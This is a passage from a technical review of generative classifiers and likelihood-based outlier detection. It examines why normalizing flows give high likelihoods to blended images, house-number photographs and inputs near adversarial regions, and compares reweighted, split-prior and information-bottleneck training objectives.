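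The result suggests that learning about the inputs can improve the posterior for images that people find ambiguous. Chang Ortega and colleagues propose, after the fact, that people disagree more about statistically unusual images, which would make p(x) informative. Their measurement doesn't test this because it uses only the posterior. The generative term might also have made the model less confident about every image, which alone can reduce the cross-entropy of an overconfident classifier.

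The experiment also does not show how a model trained by maximum likelihood would perform. Ordinary joint likelihood does not rescale the two terms, so the label would probably have far less influence than it had at α = 0.8. At α = 1, the model learns only p(x), without labels, so its poor match with the human votes is not evidence about class-conditional likelihood.

There appears to be no published test of a classifier trained purely by class-conditional likelihood on CIFAR-10H or Ambiguous-MNIST. Fetaya and colleagues found the failure on artificial blends of CIFAR-10 images. It is an open question whether such models also give misleading posteriors for naturally ambiguous photographs.

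## Why a close fit to the data does not rule out confident mistakes

A generative classifier can match the true distribution almost perfectly even when half of all inputs lie a short distance from a region where it is confidently wrong. Fetaya and colleagues proved this with an artificial dataset for which they could write down both the true density and the model. The model also assigns a high density to the inputs it misclassifies in that region, so a check on p(x) cannot catch them.

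### Why a good fit seemed to be enough

An adversarial example can escape a density check only if the model gives it a high density and confidently assigns it the wrong class. A model that fits the data well can make such mistakes only in a region with little probability. Since the density there is high, the region must also have a small volume, so one might expect few ordinary inputs to lie next to it.

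This last step fails in high dimensions. Increasing the radius of a ball by 10% multiplies its volume by 1.33 in three dimensions and by about 240,000 in 130 dimensions. The points close to a small region can therefore fill a far larger volume than the region itself.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already found a similar effect in discriminative networks. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet a search found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also proved that any classifier with a fixed error rate on the inner sphere must have errors near most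 points on that sphere. For an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 by their approximation.

Fetaya and colleagues point out that a generative classifier could still detect its mistakes despite this result, because the detector would reject a misclassified point if it had a low density under the model. The two spheres also don't overlap, so a model that misclassifies part of one sphere must assign probability to a class where that class never occurs. This makes KL(model‖data) infinite, so the result doesn't cover models for which both KL(data‖model) and KL(model‖data) are small.

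### A ball and two shells

The counterexample has two equally common classes in d dimensions, with points spread evenly within each of three regions. The regions are a ball of radius 1 centred on the origin, an inner shell from radius 1 to 1 + Δ, and an outer shell from radius 2 to 3.

A small share λ₁ of class 0 lies in the ball and the rest in the inner shell. A still smaller share λ₂ of class 1 lies in the ball and the rest in the outer shell. The model matches class 1 exactly, but for class 0 it spreads its probability evenly over the ball and the inner shell.

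The table shows how much of each class falls in each region for Δ = 0.1, d = 130, λ₁ = 0.0005 and λ₂ = λ₁/9.

| Region | Class 0, data | Class 0, model | Class 1, data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0056% |
| Inner shell | 99.95% | 99.9996% | 0% |
| Outer shell | 0% | 0% | 99.9944% |

The model gives class 0 about 1/120 of its true probability in the ball. This hardly affects the fit, because almost none of class 0 is there, but it reverses the classification. In the data, a point in the ball is nine times as likely to belong to class 0 as to class 1, so the true posterior for class 0 is 90%. Under the model, class 1 is 13 times as likely as class 0, so the posterior for class 1, the wrong class, is 93%.

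### The conditions in 130 dimensions

Fetaya and colleagues' proposition holds for any limit ε on both KL divergences, any shift Δ, and any confidence 1 − δ. Here ε is 0.01 nats and δ is 0.1, so the true posterior and the model's wrong posterior must both be at least 90%. The proof requires five inequalities.

| What the inequality ensures | Inequality | Values |
|---|---|---|
| The ball clearly belongs to class 0 | λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) ≥ 1 − δ | 0.9 ≥ 0.9 |
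| The model confidently chooses class 1 there | 1/(1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)^d) ≤ δ | 0.07 ≤ 0.1 |
| KL(model‖data) is small | λ₁ < 1 − e^(−ε) | 0.0005 < 0.00995 |
| The model underestimates class 0 in the ball, as both KL bounds assume | λ₁ > 1/(1 + Δ)^d | 0.0005 > 0.000004 |
| KL(data‖model) is small | λ₁ < ε/(d log(1 + Δ)) | 0.0005 < 0.0008 |

The actual divergences are far below the limit. KL(data‖model) is about 0.00095 nats and KL(model‖data) is about 0.00024. The wrong posterior increases the loss by an average of 2.1 nats per example in the ball, but only about one example in 3,600 falls there, so the increase averages 0.0006 nats over the whole dataset.

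The model would also look excellent in ordinary testing. Its accuracy is 99.975%, compared with 99.997% for the best possible classifier, so it makes about two more mistakes per 10,000 examples. A training set of 50,000 examples would contain only about 14 points in the ball, so a model would have little data from which to learn the correct posterior there.

Almost half of the data, however, lies in the inner shell, where the model correctly assigns every point to class 0 with complete confidence. Moving any of these points towards the origin by at most 0.1 brings it into the ball, where the model assigns it to class 1 even though the true class is still very probably 0. This shift is small compared with the typical distance of about 1.5 between two points in the inner shell. The proposition guarantees that a small shift can cause such a mistake for more than a third of the data, and in this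 example it can for 49.98%.

The density check makes no difference, because the model's density in the ball is 14 times its density in the inner shell and vastly higher than its density in the outer shell. A threshold high enough to reject points in the ball would also reject all the other data.

The shifted points aren't outliers under the true distribution either. The true density in the ball is 134 times that in the inner shell, so even a perfect density model would accept them. Only the posterior is wrong, and a density check cannot detect a wrong prediction for an input that belongs to the data distribution.

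Stricter requirements do not need many more dimensions. With the values above, the inequalities can hold in 120 or more dimensions. Reducing the KL limit to a millionth of a nat and raising the confidence to 99% increases the minimum only to 276. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the original requirements can hold with a shift of less than 0.004. The required dimension grows roughly with log(1/ε) and log((1 − δ)/δ), although the published formula has δ/(1 + δ) in the second logarithm, apparently by mistake.

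Fetaya and colleagues add two conditions to exclude degenerate examples. The first is that no ball of radius Δ contains much of the data, since otherwise a shift of Δ would not be small. In the worked case, such a ball holds less than 10⁻¹³⁰ of the probability. The second is that the distribution's total variation can be made arbitrarily small. This is doubtful if "total variation" refers to the density, because for a uniform density on a ball it equals the ball's surface area divided by its volume, a ratio that grows with dimension, but the confident mistakes do not depend on this second condition.

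### What a small KL divergence does guarantee

A close fit still limits how much the frequency of any model behaviour can differ between real data and data drawn from the model. If KL(data‖model) is at most ε nats, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.01, that is about 7 percentage points.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use this bound to extend robustness guarantees from a model to real data. They fit one Gaussian per class to a pretrained network's features and calculate how far an input can move before the predicted class changes. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the prediction is correct and provably stays the same under any change up to a given size. If certified accuracy is 80% for data drawn from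 the Gaussians and the KL divergence is at most 0.01, it is at least 73% for the real features.

This is compatible with the counterexample, because a close fit can only preserve robustness that a classifier already has on data drawn from its own model, and the counterexample's classifier is not robust even on that data. Its model places nearly all of class 0 in the inner shell, within 0.1 of the ball, so certified accuracy on the model's data for a shift of 0.1 is at most about 50%.

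The bound is also useless for the image flows discussed earlier. The possible loss reaches 100 percentage points at ε = 2 nats (about 3 bits), and the flow trained on CIFAR-10 seems to have missed the true distribution by more than a thousand bits per image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues work with features instead, and fine-tune the network to make them closer to Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, they report an accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 78.2% for changes of length 0.5. These certificates rely on an estimate of how strongly the network can amplify a small change, so they are weaker than a proof.

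### Whether images have this geometry

The proposition shows that a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee that a model will avoid confident mistakes. It does not show that natural images are arranged like the ball and shells, or that every closely fitting model fails. Fetaya and colleagues built the faulty model by hand, so the result doesn't show that maximum-likelihood training would produce it. Even with unlimited data, however, training would favour the true distribution over the faulty model by less than a thousandth of a nat per example.

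The data in Fetaya and colleagues' example allow a very robust classifier. A rule that chooses class 0 within 1.5 of the origin and class 1 beyond it is correct 99.997% of the time, and no shift smaller than 0.4 can change a correct answer. The geometry of the data makes a small error in the model dangerous, but it doesn't make that error inevitable.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove more generally that a robust classifier for equally common classes can exist only if each class concentrates on a small part of the input space. Such a classifier does exist if the classes occupy small regions that mostly lie more than twice the permitted shift apart. They suggest that natural images are concentrated in this way, since people recognise them reliably despite small changes. This supports the idea that a robust image classifier exists, but it doesn't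 show how to train one.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the geometry of real datasets more directly by searching for a region that contains a given share of the images and gains as few new ones as possible when expanded by a fixed distance. On CIFAR-10, they found a region whose share of the test images grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% after an expansion of 0.49. In the counterexample, expanding the ball by 0.1 raises its share of the data from 0.03% to 50%.

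Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared the regions they found with the errors of trained networks. A region containing 14.2% of the CIFAR-10 images grew to 29.2% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. A network trained to resist such changes misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, but attacks succeeded on 53.0%. High-dimensional geometry alone therefore does not explain the network's vulnerability. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) similarly reports a large gap between the theoretical limits on robustness and the robustness of trained classifiers, using generative models to approximate the MNIST and ImageNet distributions.

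These measurements show that mistakes on images could have few other images near them, but a trained model's mistakes may be much closer to the data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of MNIST digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from the data to its nearest mistake was only 1.3.

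Some generative classifiers have also resisted adversarial attacks well. Fetaya and colleagues cite an earlier model with state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites work reporting adversarial robustness for diffusion classifiers.

### Attacks on the trained flows

Fetaya and colleagues also attacked the reweighted and split-prior flows. Their search moved between real images of different classes and had to evade the density check. It succeeded in 100% of CIFAR-10 cases and 0% of MNIST cases for both flows. This agrees with the likelihoods of blended images, which dropped between classes on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

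The difference is especially clear because attacks on MNIST were allowed much larger changes. To count as successful, an attack on CIFAR-10 could change colour values by an average (root mean square) of only about 0.6 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The limit on MNIST was about 12 steps.

The flows were far from fitting the data closely, so their failure on CIFAR-10 isn't an example of the proposition. The MNIST result doesn't rule out undetected mistakes near real digits, because another standard attack on MNIST evaded the check in 17% of cases for the reweighted flow and 14% for the split-prior flow. On CIFAR-10, that attack succeeded in only 6% and 3% of cases, so the check would have seemed effective there if this had been the only test.

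## Whether the objective, the data, the architecture or the density test is at fault

Whether a density check works depends on more than the maximum-likelihood objective. Researchers have made failing density checks work by changing the network or the features it models while keeping the same objective, and even an exact density can be higher for outliers than for ordinary data. Fetaya and colleagues blame the objective, but their experiment to explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 changed the images and held the objective fixed.

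### Digits on photographic backgrounds

Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset that is almost as easy to classify as MNIST but much harder to model. They replaced the black background of each digit with a random CIFAR-10 photograph, shrunk and converted to greyscale. In two other versions they blurred the photographs, which removes fine detail. They then trained a flow on each version with the reweighted objective.

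| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Most the label can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 | 0.29% |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 | 0.19% |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 | 0.10% |
| Digits on unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 | 0.03% |

The last column is the label's 3.32 bits as a share of the whole description, assuming that the new images have 1,024 values each, like the padded MNIST digits.

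Even with 98% accuracy on the unblurred version, the flow gave blends a higher likelihood than the originals, as on CIFAR-10.

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the failure to image detail unrelated to the class. They argue that the class accounts for much of the uncertainty about an MNIST image, since the average image of a digit predicts most of its pixels, while a cat can appear anywhere and in any pose. This is misleading as a statement about entropy, because the label removes at most 3.32 bits whether the image shows a digit or a cat. The datasets differ in how much uncertainty remains once the label is known, and blending can cancel this remaining uncertainty, as in the two-Gaussian calculation.

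The experiment can't isolate the objective, because Fetaya and colleagues used the same loss throughout. It doesn't isolate one property of the data either, because a sharp photographic background increases entropy, pixel variance, fine texture and the number of directions in which images vary. The literature contains a separate explanation of the effect based on each of these properties. Blend results for the blurred versions could have shown whether the effect grows steadily with detail, but the published curves cover only the unblurred version.

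### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

A better-known failure led to most of the rival explanations. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The model needed 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.389 for SVHN, so it gave the house numbers a higher log-likelihood by about 3,300 bits per image. Similarly, a flow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, needed 2.958 bits per dimension for clothing and 1.833 for MNIST digits. However, a flow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

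PixelCNN also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN, as did variational autoencoders, which approximate the likelihood using hidden variables. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows did not change this. The house numbers still received higher likelihoods when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow whose determinant is the same for every image, although the determinant term had at first seemed responsible because it was much higher for SVHN.

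Their explanation is that SVHN images vary less. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the average image, which is similar for the two datasets. The difference in average log-likelihood is then

½ × trace of [curvature of the log-density × (covariance of the new data − covariance of the training data)].

They calculated that the curvature is negative in every colour channel for the flow with the constant determinant, so lower variance means higher likelihood whatever the flow's parameters are. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the variance summed over all pixels and channels is 155.9 for SVHN and 189.2 for CIFAR-10. When they reduced the variance of both datasets by moving the pixels towards mid-grey, both likelihoods rose.

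The variance approximation predicts that blends should be likely too, because averaging two unrelated images equally halves the variance. SVHN has only 18% less variance than CIFAR-10, so if the colour channels count equally, blends should gain almost three times as much log-likelihood as SVHN, which scores more than 1 bit per dimension above CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues saw only a slight rise for blends. The comparison is rough, since the approximation describes a different kind of flow, but it suggests that variance is only part of the explanation. Blends have low contrast but contain the edges of two pictures, while house numbers have both low contrast and few edges.

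*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) looks at entropy instead, which covers both contrast and complexity. The definition of KL divergence gives, for any dataset q,

average log-likelihood of q = −entropy of q − KL(q‖model).

Low-entropy data can therefore get a high likelihood even if they differ greatly from what the model has learned. In the two-Gaussian calculation with centres 8 apart, 50/50 blends have 1,065 nats less entropy than the images of one class, and their KL divergence from that class is 305 nats. The blends are more likely by the difference, 760 nats.

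The identity holds for every model, so it does not explain why a particular network has such a small KL term for SVHN. Another model could fit CIFAR-10 equally well and have a KL term large enough to cancel the advantage SVHN gets from its low entropy.

### Networks that predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the likelihood objective has limited influence on outlier detection compared with the assumptions built into the architecture.

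Each layer of a typical flow shifts and scales half of the values. Larger scale factors increase the likelihood by raising the determinant term, but they also push z away from the centre of the Gaussian, to where the density is lower, unless the shift first brings the values close to zero. To choose the right shift, the layer has to predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones. If its predictions are off by 8 brightness steps in a textured area and by 2 in a smooth one, it can use a scale factor four times as large in the smooth area, which adds 2 bits to the log-likelihood for every pixel there.

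Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture, so a layer trained to predict pixels of shirts can also predict pixels of digits. Kirichenko and colleagues observed this in a flow trained on clothing. They then made each layer predict one half of the image from the other, so that it could no longer rely on immediate neighbours. The later layers still predicted digits almost perfectly, because earlier layers had encoded information about the hidden half in the visible one.

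To weaken both mechanisms, they narrowed the networks that compute the shifts and scales. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood of clothing stayed about the same, but the likelihood of MNIST digits dropped well below it. This reversed the ranking of the two datasets without changing the objective. For a flow trained on CelebA portraits, the same change helped, but house numbers remained slightly more likely than faces.

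Kirichenko and colleagues give a short proof of why the training likelihood barely constrains a model's density on outliers. Given a bounded density, a finite training set and any finite list of outliers, they construct a second density that matches the first on every training image and is as high as desired on every outlier. They do this by moving probability from regions away from the training images into tiny balls around the outliers.

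The construction leaves zero density everywhere else, so ordinary test images would reveal it immediately. A milder version that moves only a millionth of the probability into the balls would be almost impossible to notice, and it could still make the density on the outliers arbitrarily high if the balls are small enough.

The proof counts against the objective as much as against the architecture, since the architecture determines the outcome only because the objective leaves it open. In another experiment, flows trained to maximise the likelihood of one dataset and minimise that of another learned to separate the two. The standard architecture could therefore make the distinction when the objective required it and the training data included examples of the outliers.

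The architectural explanation predicts a modest rise in likelihood for blends. Averaging reduces the prediction errors, much as it reduces the noise in the Gaussian calculation, but the extra edges make the blend harder to predict. If this explanation is right, narrower networks should lower the likelihood of blends relative to real images. Kirichenko and colleagues used other datasets as outliers rather than blends, so their results do not test this.

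They also trained flows by maximum likelihood on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. Flows trained on features of CelebA or SVHN separated them from the other datasets almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached an AUROC of only 73% against SVHN, but it usually gave CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers, whereas flows trained on pixels do the opposite. The features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixels, so the lower dimension is unlikely to be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the features reflect what the classifier had already learned from ImageNet about which details matter for recognising objects.

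### Density in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density test can fail even if the model is exact. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the data are recorded.

Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a camera stores its square. The stored value contains the same information, but its density is 5 for a brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 for 0.9. For an image with 3,072 independent values, this makes a uniformly dark picture about 9,700 bits more likely than a uniformly bright one, although the two were equally likely before squaring.

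Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the true density is positive everywhere, some invertible change of coordinates gives the data almost any ranking by density. Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates doesn't prevent this. Even if the data follow a standard Gaussian both before and after the change, an ordinary point and an outlier can swap densities. Knowing that a flow maps images to a perfect Gaussian is therefore not enough to tell which images are unusual.

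Their illustration uses 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are some shade of black, about 16 are white and one or two are a particular dark grey. People would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the white pixels occupy a volume 1,000 times smaller than the black ones, so the two groups have the same density, and only the dark grey pixels have a lower one. (The paper gives the probability of white as 1/1001³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

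The theorem assumes that the true density is positive on the outliers, which is disputed. If CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers never overlap, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero on every house number, and no smooth change of coordinates can raise it above zero. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) consider it extremely plausible that the two never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. It does, but the density could still be so small that only an extreme distortion of the coordinates would make it look normal. The theorem shows that an exact fit does not guarantee detection, but it doesn't explain why flows trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher density to house numbers in ordinary pixel coordinates, which were not chosen to make detection fail.

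A ratio of two densities for the same input avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. The posterior depends only on such ratios, so an invertible change of coordinates does not affect its evidence about a wrong label. A threshold on the joint likelihood does not have this advantage. The coordinate argument cannot be used to predict whether a blend will be more or less likely than the original images, because the answer could depend on the coordinates.

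### High density with little probability

The two-Gaussian calculation contains another explanation, which is that real images lie far from the centre of their class, where density is highest. The region where a distribution's samples usually fall is called its typical set.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that images of house numbers get high likelihoods because they lie in a region of high density outside the typical set. Their test compares the average log-likelihood of a group of inputs with its usual value and rejects the group if the average is too far above or below that value, so it can reject inputs for being too likely.

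In the Gaussian calculation, a 50/50 blend has a log-density about 19 standard deviations above that of a typical image, so this test would flag even a single blend. On the real flow, the rise was small and log-density varied widely between images. If blends were more likely by 0.1 bits per dimension, for instance, the shift would be about a sixth of the estimated standard deviation, and a difference of three standard errors would require a group of roughly 300 blends. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in groups that are either all normal or all unusual. They also point out that the test fails whenever the outliers have the same range of likelihoods as the normal data.

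Researchers disagree about whether a bad fit is to blame. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that a model that cannot represent the data should be expected to give outliers high likelihoods. In its example, maximum likelihood fits a single Gaussian whose density is highest at zero, where real data hardly ever occur. This would explain well why blended inputs get high likelihoods, since a blend also lies between groups of real data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failure of a likelihood test is not clear evidence of a bad fit, because a generalised version of the typical-set test performed well in settings where plain likelihood had failed.

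Kamkari and colleagues argue more directly that a bad fit is not the whole explanation. They compared a flow's likelihoods for outliers with those for images it had generated itself, which it fits perfectly by definition. A flow trained on FashionMNIST still gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than it gave MNIST digits.

Their explanation is based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data can vary locally. In a three-dimensional example, ordinary data have standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller standard deviation ε in the third. Outliers have standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The model gives the outliers a small total probability δ, but their peak density is higher than that of the ordinary data if ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the outliers' peak density is 1,000 times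 as high, but only about one in a million samples from the model is an outlier.

This also explains why the effect goes in one direction. A model can give simple images a high density and still rarely generate them, because they occupy little volume. If it gave complex images an equally high density over their much larger volume, it would generate them often.

Kamkari and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension around an image by counting the directions in which the flow stretches latent space by more than a small threshold. They use a related estimate for diffusion models. Their detector accepts an image only if both the likelihood and the dimension are high enough. The table shows the AUROC with and without the dimension estimate.

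| Training data and outliers | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, with dimension | Diffusion, likelihood only | Diffusion, with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Both columns use the same models, so changing the test was enough to turn a severe failure into a success. The gain is somewhat overstated, because the evaluation uses the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and no one could choose that pair without seeing the outliers. The method is also less successful with faces than with house numbers.

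Intrinsic dimension doesn't explain the high density of blends so easily. A blend can vary in every way that either of its two images can, so a set of blends should have a higher dimension than a set of real images. Under Kamkari and colleagues' argument, blends should then have a high density only if the model often generates them. But volume also depends on how far the data spread in each direction, and blending reduces that spread. Greying an image also reduces the spread without changing the dimension, and it raised the likelihood in the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues. Blends therefore fit the broader idea of high density in a small volume, since a low dimension is only one way to get a small volume.

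### Tables of data and features from 2025 and 2026

Results on tabular data suggest that maximum likelihood does not always produce this failure. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained simple flows by maximum likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, most of them with fewer than 100 features. Thresholding the likelihood gave an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of the 13 other methods they tested.

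Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to lower dimension and weaker correlations between features. The Gaussian calculation is consistent with the effect of dimension. With centres 8 apart, a 50/50 blend is more likely than a typical example only if there are more than 32 noisy dimensions. With 20, it is 3 nats less likely.

The claim that the failure is rare depends partly on a lenient definition. A dataset counts as a failure only if enough other methods beat the flow and the smallest of their leads exceeds a set margin. One method that is barely better can keep a dataset from counting as a failure, however far ahead the others are. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but the smallest lead was only 0.0002. Most of the other methods also scored below 0.5 there, so the data may simply be difficult. The average AUROC is stronger evidence because it does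 not depend on this definition. It shows that maximum likelihood isn't sufficient to cause the failure, although anomalies in a table may be quite unlike photographs from a simpler dataset.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the density test is at fault. Its experiment starts with Gaussians fitted to a classifier's features for ImageNet images. Moving the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity lowered the likelihood of the training data, but outlier detection improved at every step. Better density estimation can therefore make detection worse, even when the features contain information about the objects in an image.

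Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on the entropy explanation, and Kim and colleagues describe its remedy as changing the entropy according to similarity signals from a pretrained encoder. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that the usual corrections reduce a model's evidence to one or a few numbers. Its method works with groups of inputs and keeps the likelihoods from every part of the model.

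### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Mislabelled images provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations. An image has the same variance, complexity and pixel coordinates whichever label comes with it, so none of these can make its likelihood differ much from one label to another. The typical-set test doesn't help either, because a wrong label raises or lowers the likelihood too little for the test to detect.

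If the architectural explanation is right, a flow that relies mainly on pixel-prediction rules shared by every class will have a density that hardly depends on the label. A network that cannot use these rules should produce larger differences between classes. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) reports a related result for a Glow model with one Gaussian per class. On FashionMNIST, the model classified less accurately than ordinary discriminative networks, which means that the Gaussian of one class sometimes gave a higher likelihood to images of another. Yet samples from each Gaussian always showed the correct class. Regions with high density but little probability can therefore affect classification as well as outlier detection.

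A sharper test is to restore a blend's lost contrast by multiplying its differences from the average image by √2. In the Gaussian calculation, this turns the blend's advantage of 760 nats into a disadvantage of 8 nats. The rescaling does not change the intrinsic dimension, so if the advantage also disappeared in a trained flow, the cause would be the reduced spread of the pixel values rather than the intrinsic dimension.

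To separate the effect of the density test from that of the model's training, researchers need images whose true density they know. They could sample such images from a trained generative model, then train a flow on them. Suppose the first model gives blends of its samples a lower density than the samples themselves, as the score-based model of Zimmermann and colleagues did for real images. If the flow then gave the blends a higher density than the samples, the fault would lie in the flow or its training, since the correct density would have rejected the blends. If the first model also gave the blends a higher density, even a flow that fitted it perfectly would fail to reject them, and only a different test could help.

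Separating the effect of the objective from that of the architecture would require training each of several architectures with each of several losses on the same images, then measuring the likelihood of blends under each trained model. The digits on photographic backgrounds would suit this experiment because a flow can classify them almost perfectly and still fail on their blends.

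## Training objectives that give the label more weight

A generative classifier becomes far more accurate when the training loss gives the label more weight, but its likelihoods are still a poor way to detect wrong labels and blended images. Fetaya et al. and Ardizzone et al. trained flows with almost the same weighted loss but reached opposite conclusions about generative classification, mainly because they tested different kinds of robustness.

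### The reweighted loss

Fetaya and colleagues trained their reweighted flow to minimise

−log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x),

where D is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for the padded MNIST digits). Dividing by D turns the first term into an average per value, so the two terms have similar sizes.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight the label receives. With C equally common classes, log p(x|y) equals log p(x) + log p(y|x) + log C. Substituting this into the loss and multiplying by D gives

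−log p(x) − (D + 1) log p(y|x) − log C.

Maximum likelihood gives the label term a weight of 1, while the reweighted loss gives it a weight of 3,073 on CIFAR-10. On the scale of the original loss, ignoring the label now adds 3.32 bits, and the whole image contributes about 3.5. Fitting the images as well as PixelCNN++ does would reduce the flow's loss by only about 0.42 bits, so the flow can reduce its loss more by using the label.

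The weight matters only because the model is imperfect, since the true distribution minimises both terms whatever their weights.

Even this large weight hardly affects the joint-likelihood check for wrong labels. If the correct class leads every other class by g nats, the label term is about (C − 1)e^(−g). Multiplying this term by 3,073 is equivalent to reducing g by log 3,073, or about 8 nats (12 bits). Training therefore widens the gap by about 12 bits more than maximum likelihood would. But for the check to reach an AUROC of 0.9, a wrong label would have to add about 3,200 bits, and only a weight of around 10⁹⁶⁰ would reward a gap that wide.

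For PixelCNN++, Fetaya and colleagues multiplied the classification term by a further 1,000, which gives the label a weight of about three million. This may be one reason PixelCNN++'s fit worsened by four times as many bits as the flow's.

### The split prior

The split prior confines most of the class information to a few latent dimensions. Fetaya and colleagues divide the latent vector z into a small part z_s and a large part z_n, so that

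p(z|y) = p(z_s|y) p(z_n|z_s, y).

Each class has a Gaussian for z_s, centred on that class's one-hot vector. The large part has a Gaussian whose mean and variance can depend on the class and on z_s. The classification loss can then act on z_s as if its entries were the logits of an ordinary classifier.

A few dimensions are enough for confident predictions. If the Gaussians for z_s have a standard deviation of 0.27, an image at the centre of its own class has a log-density about 13.7 nats higher under that class than under any other. With ten classes, this gives the correct class a probability of 99.999%. The network can use the remaining dimensions to model the image, which may explain why the split prior lowered the likelihood less than reweighting alone did.

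The split prior does not increase the label's effect on the joint likelihood, because 13.7 nats is still tiny compared with the variation between images. It also did not make the density check on CIFAR-10 more secure, since the attack that searches between two real images succeeded every time against both flows.

### Remedies that failed in 2020

Fetaya and colleagues also tried to reduce the penalty for confident mistakes, first with the Laplace and Cauchy distributions mentioned earlier. At a distance of 10 from the centre, the log-density of a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 is 50 nats below its peak. With a scale of 1, the drop is 10 nats for a Laplace distribution and 4.6 nats for a Cauchy distribution. Neither distribution helped, nor did mixtures of either one with a Gaussian at the same centre.

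They then tried a version of label smoothing in which an image belongs to the Gaussian of its labelled class with probability 1 − ε and to one of the others with probability ε. Symmetric label noise produces the same mixture. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the log-density of an image near the wrong centre is at most 4.5 nats lower than it would be under that centre's own Gaussian. Label smoothing also had little or no effect.

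A likely reason for both failures is that these changes make mistakes cheaper without making correct use of the label more valuable.

The last attempt changed the objective more fundamentally by adding an adversarial loss to the likelihood. This loss comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its images from real ones. An ordinary GAN provides no density, but a flow used as the generator still gives exact likelihoods. Fetaya and colleagues tried several ways of including the class, but found the models very hard to train. Because the training failed, the experiment doesn't show whether a successfully trained flow of this kind would reject blends or wrong labels.

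### The information-bottleneck loss

Ardizzone and colleagues arrived at a weighted loss from information theory. The information bottleneck is a principle for learning a representation Z of an input X that keeps information about the label Y and discards the rest. It minimises

I(X,Z) − β I(Y,Z),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the value of information about the label.

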